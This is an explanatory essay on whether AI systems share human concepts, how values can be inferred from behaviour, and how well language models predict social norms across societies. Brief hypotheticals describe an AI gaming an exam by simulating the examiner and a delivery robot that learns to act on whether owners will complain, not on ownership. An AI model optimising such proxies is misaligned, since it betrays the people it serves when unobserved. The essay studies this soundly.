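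Researchers can test this by giving photographs to a vision model and their captions to a language model. Each model turns each item into a long list of numbers. Researchers compare the relations between items, because the two models' lists can't be compared directly. For example, if the vision model represents photographs of a harbour and a fishing boat as close together, they check whether the language model does the same with the captions. One measure, mutual nearest neighbours, counts how many of an item's ten closest neighbours are the same in both models. Another, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the overall pattern of similarities among all the items.

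Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two ways such scores can rise without any real agreement. First, CKA gives a positive score even to unrelated representations, and this chance score grows with the length of the lists, which tend to be longer in bigger models. The chance score for nearest neighbours stays low, at about 1% (10/1,023) in a test with 1,024 items. Second, researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers, and so more chances of a high score by luck.

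Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the captions among the photographs. Any agreement that remained had to be due to chance. They repeated the shuffle many times, always taking the best match across layers as the original researchers had, and counted only agreement above a threshold set by the shuffled scores.

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. More capable language models matched the vision models more closely on which items were near each other, but not on the distances between them. They call this more modest claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

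Others dispute how much convergence the correction removes. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) attributes the disappearance of overall convergence at least partly to correcting the best match across layers, and concludes that the question is still open. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that the measures differ in what they compare, as well as in whether they cover close neighbours or the whole arrangement. So it is premature to say that networks' representations match only locally, although the match between neighbours survives the correction best.

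Researchers also disagree about the cause of this similarity. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and found that untrained networks were more alike (a CKA score of 0.864) than trained ones (0.612). It attributes the similarity that remains after training to shared architecture and data, and finds no evidence of a common model of reality. The scores don't quite establish this, because training might replace one kind of similarity with another, and CKA is one of several measures that Gröger and colleagues found to give inflated scores. But they show that two networks can look alike before either has learned anything. By contrast, *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, although it too reports that the measures are inconsistent.

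None of this tests institutions directly. A model might place a photograph of a wedding close to one of a funeral because both show flowers and people in dark suits. An institutional version of the neighbour test would measure whether a model places a telephoned share order closer to a typed one or to Mrs Gardner's call about the wine. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) also notes that researchers have done little to test convergence in models that predict the effects of actions. An agent in a shop or on a pavement would rely on such models.

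### The case for alien concepts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, has long doubted that such a system would think in human terms, and once wrote that its thoughts would be "utterly alien on a staggering scale". Wentworth quotes this in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, a 2024 post that traces most of their disagreement to the natural abstraction hypothesis. He puts the chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about the hypothesis at perhaps 10–20%. If Yudkowsky is right, Wentworth argues, people could not reliably give an AI instructions, because it might have no workable translation of their words.

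Yudkowsky's reply to the post is more qualified than the line Wentworth quotes. He expects some overlap in concepts used only to predict the natural world, and wouldn't be surprised if an AI had distinct thoughts about electrons. He expects less overlap in concepts about what one can do with things, because these depend on the thinker's abilities. He thinks the largest differences would be in concepts that involve facts about the thinker's own mind.

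Yudkowsky's example is "easy to understand". Whether an explanation is easy depends on who is trying to follow it, though people tend to treat ease as a property of the explanation itself. An AI that experiences nothing like effort might lack this category and instead classify problems by which of seven families of methods would solve them. Yudkowsky allows that this concept may be general enough for the AI to have a counterpart anyway. He is more worried about human values and about corrigibility, an AI's readiness to accept correction from people. He thinks both depend heavily on human minds, and that most people fail to notice this because they mistake the boundaries of their concepts for boundaries in the world. Separately, he doubts that current training methods could reliably direct an AI towards an intended goal, even if it had the right concept.

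A commenter on the post replies to Yudkowsky that human minds are part of the AI's environment. A system that predicts people has to model whatever their behaviour depends on, including what they find easy. Ebenezer Dukakis, another commenter, similarly thinks he could learn what extraterrestrials find easy to understand by studying them, without examining his own mind. The evidence would include which lessons their children repeated and which instructions they got wrong.

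This answers the claim that an AI could not learn such concepts, but not the claim that it would find them less natural than we do. A teacher can judge whether an explanation is too hard by trying to follow it herself. An AI with a very different mind would first have to build a model of the pupil, and it would do so only if the difference affected its predictions or rewards.

### Translating between ontologies

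Wentworth offers an extreme case in the same discussion, an AI that models the whole world as quantum fields. Its model contains people, in the sense that it simulates the fields that make them up, but its reasoning never uses the category "person". Anyone giving it an instruction in its own terms would have to specify people, money and everything else in the instruction as patterns in those fields.

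The AI could presumably pass an exam in economics, but Wentworth argues that this wouldn't show it could do the translation itself, because it could pass without using any economics. It would simulate the examiner's response to each possible answer and write down whichever one produced the highest mark. This is the Martian method again, now used to achieve a goal as well as to predict.

The method relies on people being there to correct it. Suppose somebody tells the AI to reorganise a company in a way its owners would accept. While the owners are present, the AI can simulate their reactions as physical events, and their objections will reveal any mistakes. Later it has to make decisions that no owner will ever see. There is then no actual reaction to predict, so the AI has to use a stand-in for the owners' judgement to estimate what they would have accepted. Training has checked that stand-in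 only in cases where there was a real reaction to compare it with.

An AI with this much computing power could simulate asking the owners about a plan, but it would have to decide which meeting to simulate. The owners might accept the plan after a two-minute presentation and reject it after reading the contracts. To choose the right meeting, the AI needs some idea of what it means to give informed consent on behalf of a company, which its model lacks.

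No real system could carry out this AI's calculations, and Wentworth says he is playing devil's advocate, but the translation problem doesn't depend on those calculations. When an agent replaces its model of the world, a goal defined in the old model may have no clear meaning in the new one. Peter de Blanc called this an ontological crisis in 2011. For example, a program might be told to keep £200 in a shop's till when its model represents money only as notes and coins. If an upgraded model represents money as entries in accounts, it is unclear whether a customer's card payment is "in the till".

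Natural latents offer partial protection. Wentworth and Lorell show that the new model must contain enough information to recover the old concept if that concept was a natural latent over things both models predict, and the new model fully explains how those things are related. They hope this will help explain why good scientific concepts survive a change of theory. For the shop program, "what the shop can spend" is more likely to survive the upgrade than "what is in the drawer". But the theorem doesn't show how to find the old concept in the new model, or whether the translation would be short enough to use.

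### Money, law, customs and dignity

Money meets the redundancy condition unusually well. Somebody who had never heard of it could discover it from shop prices, payslips, bank records or what thieves steal. Laws can also be inferred from many sources. If a council lost its record of a speed limit, it could still recover the limit from the signs, the drivers or old fines. A predictor that learned from several of these sources would predict better if it represented what they had in common.

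Dennett gives a further reason to expect convergence when a system has many connections with the world. We might say that a thermostat believes the room is too cold, but the same mechanism could control the water level in a tank, so the description fits only loosely. If the device could also see people shivering, buy fuel and check the weather stripping, very few other environments would suit it, and its internal states would be much more specifically about heat. Similarly, a model trained only on lists of balances might not distinguish money from points in a game, but it could hardly confuse them if it also had to predict wages, burglaries and tax returns.

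Particular institutional facts may leave far fewer traces than the institution itself. If two people sign a contract this morning and lock the only copy in a drawer, almost nobody else could infer the obligation they have created, so a model can have the concept of a contract but have no information about this one.

Mediation is harder to satisfy than redundancy. Knowing that a note is valid doesn't explain why sales in two towns rise together before Christmas. A variable that fully explained the correlation between the towns' sales would have to include the season, inflation and much else, and different minds could divide that information differently. One might represent who owns a bicycle and who currently has it, while another might represent who could ride it away now and who would win in court. These pairs could carry the same information about every case either mind had seen, and they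 would be equivalent under Wentworth and Lorell's mathematics. They could still lead to different decisions about a bicycle in a country with no courts.

An arbitrary custom can be easy to learn if information about it spreads widely. No law of physics favours driving on the left, but an hour beside any British road would be enough to discover the custom. Other information reaches only a small area. In the AXRP interview, Filan asks about a house that beams an episode of *The Simpsons* in one direction, and Wentworth answers that the episode would be a natural abstraction only within the beam. Similarly, a family's rule that nobody sits in the late grandfather's chair affects everyone at the table but nobody three streets away, so an extremely capable system could be unaware of the rule if it had never observed the family.

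People disagree about what some institutions include. In the discussion under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, one participant lists marriage with apples and gluons as a concept that doesn't depend on the thinker's own mind. Martin Randall objects that after a Catholic annulment and a civil divorce, a priest might say the couple had never been married, while he would say they had. Searle's formula accounts for much of this disagreement, since the ceremony counted as a marriage in civil law but not in canon law. A model could represent both facts and predict what each institution would do. If the priest and Randall argued about whether the couple were *really* married, the model could predict the argument without having to settle it.

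Dignity may not have even that much structure. Wentworth suggests that a sign of a word with no natural abstraction behind it is that people who use it keep getting confused, because no two of them have quite the same concept. He distinguishes this from a concept with clear central cases and uncertain borderline ones, such as "fish" before biologists settled the position of whales. Dignity has some clear cases. Few people would deny that a hospital insults a patient's dignity by leaving him undressed in a corridor. But in debates about assisted dying, people on both sides appeal to dignity, and they don't seem to disagree only about borderline cases. A good predictor would probably represent several related concepts and which people use each one. Predictive accuracy would not settle which concept deserves respect, because that is a question about values.

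### Concepts forced by the world and concepts inherited from text

Today's language models learned from people's writing, so it is not very surprising that they have human concepts. Someone who writes "she sold her bicycle" has already divided the scene into an owner, a thing owned and a transfer. Using the same division helps a model predict the next word, though it might not help a system that had learned only by watching the street. If two language models have similar concepts of ownership, that may be partly because they were trained on much of the same text.

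The comparisons between vision and language models are better evidence, because some vision models learn from images without captions. But those images still reflect human interests, since photographers choose their subjects. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) also questions whether similar representations imply a single underlying reality. On its more modest reading of the Platonic hypothesis, models may converge on a statistical model of whatever process generates their observations. For a language model, that process includes the habits of the people who wrote the text.

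A cleaner experiment would train systems with different designs on video of markets and streets, with no speech, writing or human labels, and then look for an internal state that tracked ownership through sales, loans and thefts. If all the systems developed one, that would suggest the structure of human life favours the concept. If none did until the researchers added text, it would seem more likely that systems learn the concept from human writing.

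An inherited concept can still be a good one. People inherit most of their concepts too. They learn what a mortgage is from other people, for example, rather than by watching houses. An AI also has a practical reason to keep human concepts, since without them it couldn't make use of human books and would have to rediscover subjects such as chemistry by experiment.

The difference matters when training moves away from text. If the structure of the world makes a concept useful, a system that lost it would tend to learn it again, whereas a concept inherited from human text might last only as long as training rewarded it. For example, a delivery robot built on a language model would begin with most of what people mean by "owner". If its designers then trained it for years with a penalty for each complaint, it could come to act on whether somebody will complain about an object being moved, rather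 than whether the object belongs to somebody, even if it could still define ownership perfectly. It would treat a bicycle the same way on most days, but it might not if the owner were abroad for a month and not there to complain.

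## Does predicting what people do reveal what they value?

People's behaviour, like the delivery robot's, can have more than one explanation. A woman who joins the back of the coffee queue every morning may value fairness, fear other customers' disapproval, or queue out of habit. An AI built to help her would need to know which, because she might welcome a way to skip the queue unnoticed or be appalled by it.

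Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that observing a person's behavior is not enough to determine what they want, even when it allows perfect prediction of what they will do.

### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann explain a person's behaviour using a reward function and a planner. The reward function R assigns every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1, which measures how much the person wants it. The planner p turns a reward function into a policy π, which specifies what she does in each situation. The planner includes her reasoning, biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) explains her behaviour if p(R) = π.

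Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows π, and so knows what she would do even in situations that never arise. The observer still has to work out R, which π does not determine. For any reward function, some planner would turn it into her actual behaviour, because a planner can ignore the reward and produce π regardless. Armstrong and Mindermann connect this to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption.

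The usual remedy in machine learning is to prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something. They then describe three absurd explanations, which they call degenerate pairs:

1. The reward is zero for everything, and the planner produces π whatever the reward. She wants nothing and simply does what she does.
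2. The reward is 1 for whatever she actually does and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. She wants exactly what she does at every moment and never makes a mistake.
3. The reward is −1 for whatever she actually does and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward. She hates everything she does and always does it.

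A short program can build any of these pairs from π. Any other explanation must also contain enough information to produce π, since applying its planner to its reward gives π. So no explanation can be much simpler than the degenerate ones.

A sensible explanation can be reversed in the same way as the second pair. Let −p be the planner that treats any reward as p would treat its negative. Then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π. Reversing both signs adds very little to the program, so the reversed explanation is about as simple as the sensible one. Unlike the degenerate pairs, it may not be among the simplest explanations, but a preference for simplicity gives almost no reason to choose the sensible explanation over it.

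These results depend on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation took a single character and every other explanation took millions of characters. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which the steps that build the absurd pairs are short. They also conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. Their main evidence is how much detail the sensible explanation would need. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible planner would have to include both effects.

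These explanations predict the same behaviour, but they imply different ways to help. Suppose the woman leaves her purse on the counter. Under the sensible explanation, an AI should call after her. If we assume she wants whatever she does, it should let her go, because she wanted to leave the purse. If we reverse the sensible explanation, she wants to lose the purse, so the AI should hide it.

### The coffee queue

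The three ordinary explanations for her queueing make different predictions in some situations. For example, a café might have customers write their orders on tickets and hang them at the end of a rail. If the barista is in the storeroom and the other customers are outside, the woman could move her ticket to the front without anyone finding out. Another café might have a winding lane between ropes, and she might arrive when it is empty except for a barista with his back turned.

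| Explanation | Could move her ticket unnoticed | Finds the roped lane empty |
|---|---|---|
| She values fairness | Leaves it | Ducks under the rope |
| She fears disapproval | Moves it | Ducks under the rope |
| She queues by habit | Leaves it | Walks the whole lane |
| She wants unfairness and always picks what she wants least | Leaves it | Ducks under the rope |

If she were acting out of fear, she would move her ticket up the rail when nobody was watching. Fairness and habit would both lead her to leave it where it is, so the empty lane is needed to tell those two apart. Ducking under the rope there takes nobody's turn, so fairness would not stop her, but habit would. Real evidence would be harder to interpret, since she may have more than one motive, or feel watched even when she is alone.

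The explanation that she acts from habit resembles the degenerate explanation that she wants nothing. But the habit explanation is only about one routine, so what she does in the empty lane could refute it. No behaviour could refute the degenerate explanation, because it covers everything she does, including ducking under the rope.

The explanation in the last row of the table reverses both the reward and the planner in the first, so watching her in a third café wouldn't show which is right. Suppose fairness makes leaving the ticket worth 0.5 to her and the longer wait is worth −0.2, for a total of 0.3, while moving the ticket is worth 0. On the first explanation, she chooses the higher number and leaves the ticket. On the reversed explanation, leaving it is worth −0.3 and moving it is worth 0, and she chooses the lower number, so she still leaves it. A new situation would change the numbers,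 but the two explanations would again predict the same choice. Asking her wouldn't help either, because her answer is also an action. If she says she would hate to push in, the reversed explanation predicts that answer too.

### What people assume about one another

Armstrong and Mindermann point out that their result applies to human observers too, yet people often agree about what somebody wants and when she is being irrational. They conclude that people must share assumptions about which desires are likely and what behaviour is roughly sensible. They call these normative assumptions, and hope that a machine could infer the rest from a small set of them and enough data.

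One way to give a machine such assumptions is for its designers to write them in. Many systems that learn from human choices assume Boltzmann rationality, which Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, write as:

P(c) ∝ exp(β × E[U(c)])

When β is positive, a person is more likely to choose an option the higher its expected utility. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and the larger β is, the more reliably she takes the better option. If leaving the ticket is worth 0.3, moving it is worth 0 and β is 10, she leaves it about 95% of the time. She also leaves it about 95% of the time if leaving it is worth −0.3, moving it is worth 0 and β is −10, which means she tends to take the worse option. Designers can exclude this second explanation by requiring β to be positive, but no data could justify that requirement.

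Boltzmann rationality allows for random mistakes but not systematic ones. If somebody means to go to sleep at eleven but scrolls through her phone until two every night, the model counts each night as more evidence that she prefers scrolling. Designers could add known biases to the planner, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that leaving one out could still lead to wrong inferences. A system that tried to learn people's biases and preferences together would face Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again.

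A machine could also learn normative assumptions from human writing, which is probably the most practical source. Novels, court reports and advice columns are full of judgements about why people act as they do and when they are fooling themselves, and a language model can learn to predict these judgements. Armstrong and Mindermann's result doesn't rule this out, but it does mean that the machine can't learn from the text alone to treat the judgements as true. The designers have to give it that instruction and decide whose judgements to use. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and other work in which the order of questions changed people's accounts of their own values.

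Examining how a person reaches a decision might reveal more about their values than the decision does. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house that only four tens can beat. Bob has been playing very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want his money and think he probably doesn't have the tens, judging by the cards. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and think he does have them, judging by his manner. If Alice were a program, its code might show whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether it called when those chances were high or low. But this works only if the variable labelled as her chance of winning represents that chance, and human brains don't have such labels.

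### The pointers problem

Even a perfectly rational person's values could be hard to identify, because they depend on how she conceives of the world. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth argues that human values are mostly about latent variables, which people infer using their world models rather than observe directly. For example, people care about trees, friends and whether somebody is happy, but they have to infer these things from evidence such as the light that reaches their eyes.

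A person's choices can reveal only her estimates of these variables, and only when her choices affect them. She may care whether strangers in a distant city are happy, but if nothing she does affects them, her behaviour gives no evidence of it. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, De Font-Reaulx uses the term "value generalization problem" for the task of predicting the rest of a person's values from such a limited sample.

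People want things to be good as well as to look good. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows somebody pictures of possible worlds and asks her to rank them. She gives a low rank to a world where the news shows mass graves, but not to one where the killings go unreported, because she doesn't notice them. The AI might conclude that she prefers massacres to stay out of the news. To correct this, it would have to find what her idea of a massacre refers to in the world, and use that instead of her reaction to a picture.

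Wentworth's pointers problem is to work out which variables in the world, or in another world model, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, and what that correspondence means. Some latent variables may have no counterpart. His example is someone who values the happiness of ghosts. An AI that plans with this person's model of the world would be using a false model, but a more accurate model wouldn't contain the thing the person values.

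Suppose the family that keeps the late grandfather's chair empty believes his ghost sits in it. An AI that didn't believe in ghosts could encourage the belief, ignore it, or treat the empty chair as a way of remembering him. The last option seems kindest, but the family might not accept remembrance as a substitute for looking after him. They might not know whether they would accept it until they stopped believing in the ghost.

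The woman in the queue has a more ordinary version of the problem. She wants customers to get their coffee in turn, and she formed her idea of a turn when she could see everybody who was waiting. Then the café starts taking orders through an app. An AI managing the orders could rank customers by when they ordered or by when they arrived. For people at the counter, the two had always been nearly the same, so her past behaviour wouldn't show which she meant by a turn.

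If a concept is a natural abstraction, as the concept of a tree probably is, an AI's own model is likely to contain a counterpart. An AI can also learn what "turn" means from how people use the word. But when the app is introduced, people have not yet agreed how the word applies to a customer who orders through the app while on a bus.

### Learning from the state of a room

An AI may be able to learn about people without seeing them act. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) starts from the observation that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. In its main example, Alice tells a household robot to go to a purple door but forgets to tell it not to break the vase on the way. The vase is still intact even though she has been walking around the room, which suggests she took care to avoid it.

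Their algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, assumes that Alice's reward is a weighted sum of features such as the number of broken vases. For each set of weights θ, it considers every past that could have led to the present state of the room, s₀. It then looks for the weights that make this state most probable:

θ* = argmax ln p(s₀ | θ)

If Alice hadn't cared about vases, more of her likely routes would have gone through the vase, and it would probably be broken. The intact vase is therefore evidence that she gives broken vases a negative weight. Her attitude to the carpet barely affects the probability of the final state, because walking on it leaves no trace in this simulation.

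Shah and colleagues tested the algorithm in small simulated rooms. The robot went round the vase and avoided stepping on a moving toy train. In another test, it had no task, but it saw two apples in a basket that had been empty when Alice started, and it began to harvest apples. The researchers also compared it with robots that avoided side effects by limiting change. In one room, a toy train needed batteries, and one of the two spares was already gone. The robots that limited change treated using the other battery as a side effect, so they let the train stop when their instructions mentioned only the door. The robot that simulated the past put the remaining battery in the train.

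That robot did the right thing partly for the wrong reason. It inferred both that Alice wanted the train to run and that she disliked having batteries around, because the two explained the missing battery almost equally well. If a visitor had offered her a box of new batteries, the robot might have tried to refuse them.

The method also cannot infer that Alice cares about something her actions never put at risk. In one room, the vase was far from any sensible route between her known starting point and her destination, so its survival was no evidence that she cared about it, and the robot walked through the vase. When the robot was uncertain where Alice had started, it considered routes that passed the vase, and it avoided the vase. Similarly, Shah and colleagues note that the atmosphere contains oxygen in spite of human activity, so their algorithm would not infer that people want to breathe.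 They think this limitation matters little for a household robot but could matter more for more capable systems.

Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies, because the algorithm assumes that Alice is Boltzmann-rational. An Alice who loved broken vases and always chose what she wanted least would have left the room in the same state. Shah and colleagues also gave the robot hand-coded features and complete knowledge of how the room worked. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) replaced the hand-coded features with learned ones and trained models to simulate human actions backwards in time. Given a single state, their algorithm reproduced a specific skill in a physics simulator.

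The state of a room can show that people avoid something without showing why. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) describes a robot that can reach its goal by a paved path or across an untrodden carpet. The robot infers that it should keep off the carpet. The carpet might be valuable, belong to somebody else, or be reserved for prayer. The robot would need to know the reason before deciding whether to cross the carpet to help somebody who had fainted on the other side.

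Alice is also free to arrange the room as she likes, whereas many public places reflect the wishes of whoever paid for them. If a town hall has steps and no ramp, a robot shouldn't infer that the residents want to keep wheelchair users out.

### Thick models of value

All these methods infer a function that scores outcomes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that this is the wrong target because, in their view, people construct preferences from reasons and values, and some values have no common scale. A woman deciding whether to take a job far from her sick father may have no preference until she has thought about it, and may never be able to say how much salary a visit is worth. A utility function inferred from her final choice would imply a trade-off between salary and visits that she had never accepted.

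They propose that an AI system should instead meet the standards appropriate to its social role, such as those of a good assistant, and that everyone affected should negotiate these standards. They present this as a research agenda and say they offer no decisive argument for any one claim. The proposal also requires the AI to understand roles, which are institutional facts. A hospital porter and a surgeon may both push the same trolley, but they have different duties to the patient on it because of their roles.

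Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, describe what a system might represent instead of preferences. They call their approach thick models of value, partly after the thick descriptions that Geertz took from Ryle. A utility function might record that the woman in the café gives 0.3 to leaving her ticket and 0 to moving it. A thick model would also record four things that those numbers leave out:

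- Her reasons. She keeps her place because she thinks nobody's time matters more than anyone else's.
- What the act counts as. Hanging a ticket at the end of the rail counts as taking a place in the queue, by a constitutive rule of the kind Searle described.
- Whether she is following a shared norm or a private taste, as when she orders oat milk.
- Whether a change in her values is one she would endorse on reflection, or the result of pressure, manipulation or addiction.

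This information would help with the café's app, because an AI could consider which order of serving customers treats their time equally. It could also explain why she lets a man with a screaming baby go ahead of her and doesn't think he has pushed in.

Edelman and colleagues' main example is Moral Graph Elicitation, a method whose development was led by their co-author Oliver Klingefjord. Participants were asked how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. A language model interviewed each of them about what they would pay attention to when choosing a response. Some who began with "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" came to favour giving the girl a chance to talk to trusted mentors with more experience of life. Participants then judged whether somebody who moved from one value to another in that situation would become wiser, and these judgements were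 combined into a graph. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value had not won.

That figure shows that participants found the method acceptable, but not that the graph recorded their values correctly or that an AI guided by it would act well. Edelman and colleagues list whether such an AI would act well as an open question, and describe thick models as mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

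Defenders of utility functions can reply that a sufficiently detailed one could include all of this by scoring outcomes differently according to people's roles, reasons and norms. Edelman and colleagues largely concede that this is mathematically possible but argue that the number of possible states would become impractical. Economists have also proposed correcting preferences that are distorted by addiction or false beliefs. Edelman and colleagues answer that the preferences themselves do not show which influences need correcting, so whoever corrects them has to rely on a view about what is good for people.

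That answer applies to thick models too. A rule about what counts as a value is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, so it can't be inferred from the data alone. A thick model has the advantage that people can read the assumption and object to it. For example, Moral Graph Elicitation filters out ideological slogans and anything that matters only as a means to something else. A devout participant might object to this rule, because to somebody who believes that scripture is God's word, obeying it may be the value itself, and the advice to consult a mentor may seem a weaker substitute.

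Edelman and colleagues also criticise the common practice of writing an AI's values as plain text, which they argue has too little structure to produce consistent decisions. For example, if an AI is told to be helpful and a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, it could decide that helping means giving the answers, refusing, or explaining the ideas behind them. But the values in Edelman and colleagues' own example are also sentences, with added structure from a required format and links between values. It is unclear how much more consistently an AI would apply values written this way.

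Interviews can also change the values they are meant to record. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form preferences through interaction, so a system that aims only to satisfy those preferences cannot distinguish respecting people's choices from shaping what they want. Interviews about values raise the same concern. After ten minutes with a chatbot, the woman from the café might say that she queues because everybody's time matters equally. She might have believed this for years without putting it into words, or the chatbot might have given her a flattering reason for a habit.

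## How well do current language models know human norms?

Researchers can measure how well a language model has learned people's judgements about behaviour by asking it to predict survey results. For example, people might rate how appropriate it is to sing on a bus, and the model would estimate their average rating. The best models are very good at this within a single society, but much worse at predicting how societies differ, how people within a society disagree, or what people do when somebody breaks a norm.

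### The average American

Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) obtained the most favourable result in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*. They used a survey of 555 people in the United States, which paired 37 behaviours, such as belching, flirting and working on a laptop, with 15 situations, such as a bus, a church and a job interview, to make 555 scenarios. Each participant rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), and each scenario received about 40 ratings. The researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 five times to estimate each scenario's average rating, and averaged its answers.

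GPT-4.5's estimates explained 89% of the variation in the average ratings (R² = 0.89) and missed them by 0.68 points on average, a smaller error than that of any of the 555 participants. Because participants could give only whole numbers, the researchers also rounded the model's estimates, which were still closer to the average ratings than those of 553 participants. With the same rounding, Gemini 2.5 Pro came closer than 98.7% of participants, GPT-5 than 97.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 than 96.0%. GPT-5 was slightly better than GPT-4.5 at telling which scenarios were more acceptable than others (R² = 0.91) but worse at placing them on the scale, with an average error of 0.81 points before rounding.

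However, the model's task was to estimate the average rating, while each participant gave a personal one. Suppose 20 people give reading in church a 4 and another 20 give it an 8. The average is 6, so each person is two points away from it, even if they all know that opinion is evenly divided. A model that answers 6 makes no error. The participants' scores therefore depend on how much they disagree as well as on how much they know.

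Strimling and colleagues argue that people who rate appropriateness are mainly estimating a shared standard, not stating a preference. That seems right for shouting in church, which hardly anyone would rate highly out of personal taste. It is less convincing for kissing at the cinema, because someone may see nothing wrong with it but know that other people do. The researchers accept that future work could also ask people to predict the average. In *LLM knowledge of social norms*, the mathematician Haggstrom (2025) describes the test as rigged in favour of humans, because human opinion defines the right answers. But the model had the advantage of being asked to predict the average, while people gave their own ratings. Haggstrom also points out that the study tests whether models know norms, not whether they are inclined to follow them. The R² of 0.89 doesn't depend on the comparison with individuals,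 and it is good evidence that GPT-4.5 knew what survey respondents found acceptable on average.

GPT-4.5's largest error was on waving to a friend in one's own room, which it rated 3.02 and people rated 7.72. It was also too strict about reading in church (2.73 against 6.43) and mumbling at the cinema (1.27 against 4.00), and too lenient about running at a football game (7.77 against 4.55) and kissing at the cinema (7.41 against 4.57). Strimling and colleagues suggest that people took reading in church to mean hymns and scripture, while the model interpreted it as someone reading alone. Mumbling usually sounds rude, but it is the most considerate way to talk in a cinema. Films and novels may portray kissing at the cinema more favorably than other moviegoers would. GPT-4.5 may have interpreted running at a football game as something the players do.

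Some of these errors look more like misunderstandings of the question than ignorance of American manners. But the four models tended to err in the same direction, with correlations between their errors of 0.29 to 0.60, so asking several models is less of a safeguard than asking several people. A newer model could also be worse on a particular scenario, as when Claude Sonnet 4 underrated reading in class by 5.74 points.

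### Differences between societies

In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, three of the same researchers (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) tested whether models know how norms differ between societies. They used a survey in which 25,422 people in 90 societies had rated 150 scenarios on a scale from −2.5 to +2.5, and asked four models to estimate each society's average rating of each scenario. After exploring GPT-5's answers, they publicly registered two predictions before testing the other three models, and both held.

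To measure the size of the differences, the study divided the standard deviation of a model's estimates across societies by the standard deviation of the survey averages. A ratio of 1 means that the estimates varied as much across societies as the survey averages did. The study also calculated the correlation between the estimates and the survey averages across societies, which is high only if the model correctly identifies which societies are more tolerant of the behaviour.

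| Model | Size of differences between societies | Correlation across societies | Correlation within a society | Respondents it beat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.83 | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.83 | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 58% |

All four models understated the differences between societies by more than half, and for many scenarios they were poor at identifying which societies were more tolerant. Sampling noise in the survey explains only part of this. After correction for noise, the models' differences were still only 0.47 to 0.54 times the measured size, and their correlations with the survey results were 0.26 to 0.40.

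Within a society, the same models' estimates matched the survey closely. Both results can be true because societies largely agree about which behaviours are worse than others. These invented figures for two countries illustrate this.

| Scenario | Survey, country A | Survey, country B | Model, country A | Model, country B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laughing at a party | 2.2 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Talking in a library | −1.4 | −0.6 | −1.2 | −1.3 |
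| Shouting at a funeral | −2.3 | −1.9 | −2.3 | −2.3 |

In each country, the model's estimates correlate with the survey at above 0.98. But it estimates the differences between the countries at only a sixth of their real size on average, and it is wrong about which country is more tolerant at the party and in the library, so a model that ignored the country's name could do about as well.

Across the scenarios within a society, the real models spread their ratings 1.3 to 1.6 times as widely as people did, so their ratings were not simply cautious. The wider spread barely affects a correlation, but it adds to the average error, which helps explain why the models beat far fewer people than in the American study. GPT-5 came closer to the average than 97.8% of the Americans, but it beat only 55% of respondents in a typical society here, and as few as 5% in one. The two studies used different scenarios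 and rating scales, so these figures aren't strictly comparable.

The models did best on kissing and flirting. GPT-5's correlations across societies were 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, compared with 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. More generally, models did better on behaviour that people consider vulgar, possibly because people write about it more explicitly. For example, a guidebook is more likely to warn visitors about kissing in public than to say how much to talk in a waiting room. Eriksson and colleagues treat this explanation as provisional because the survey covered only 15 behaviours.

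There is some evidence that cultural variation follows a pattern a model could learn. Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2026), in *Same flavours, different taste buds*, predicted 76% of the variance in norms about 19 morally contentious behaviours from three factors: how much moral concern a behaviour arouses, the type of concern, and how sensitive a society is to that type. It is unclear whether norms about newspapers are equally predictable.

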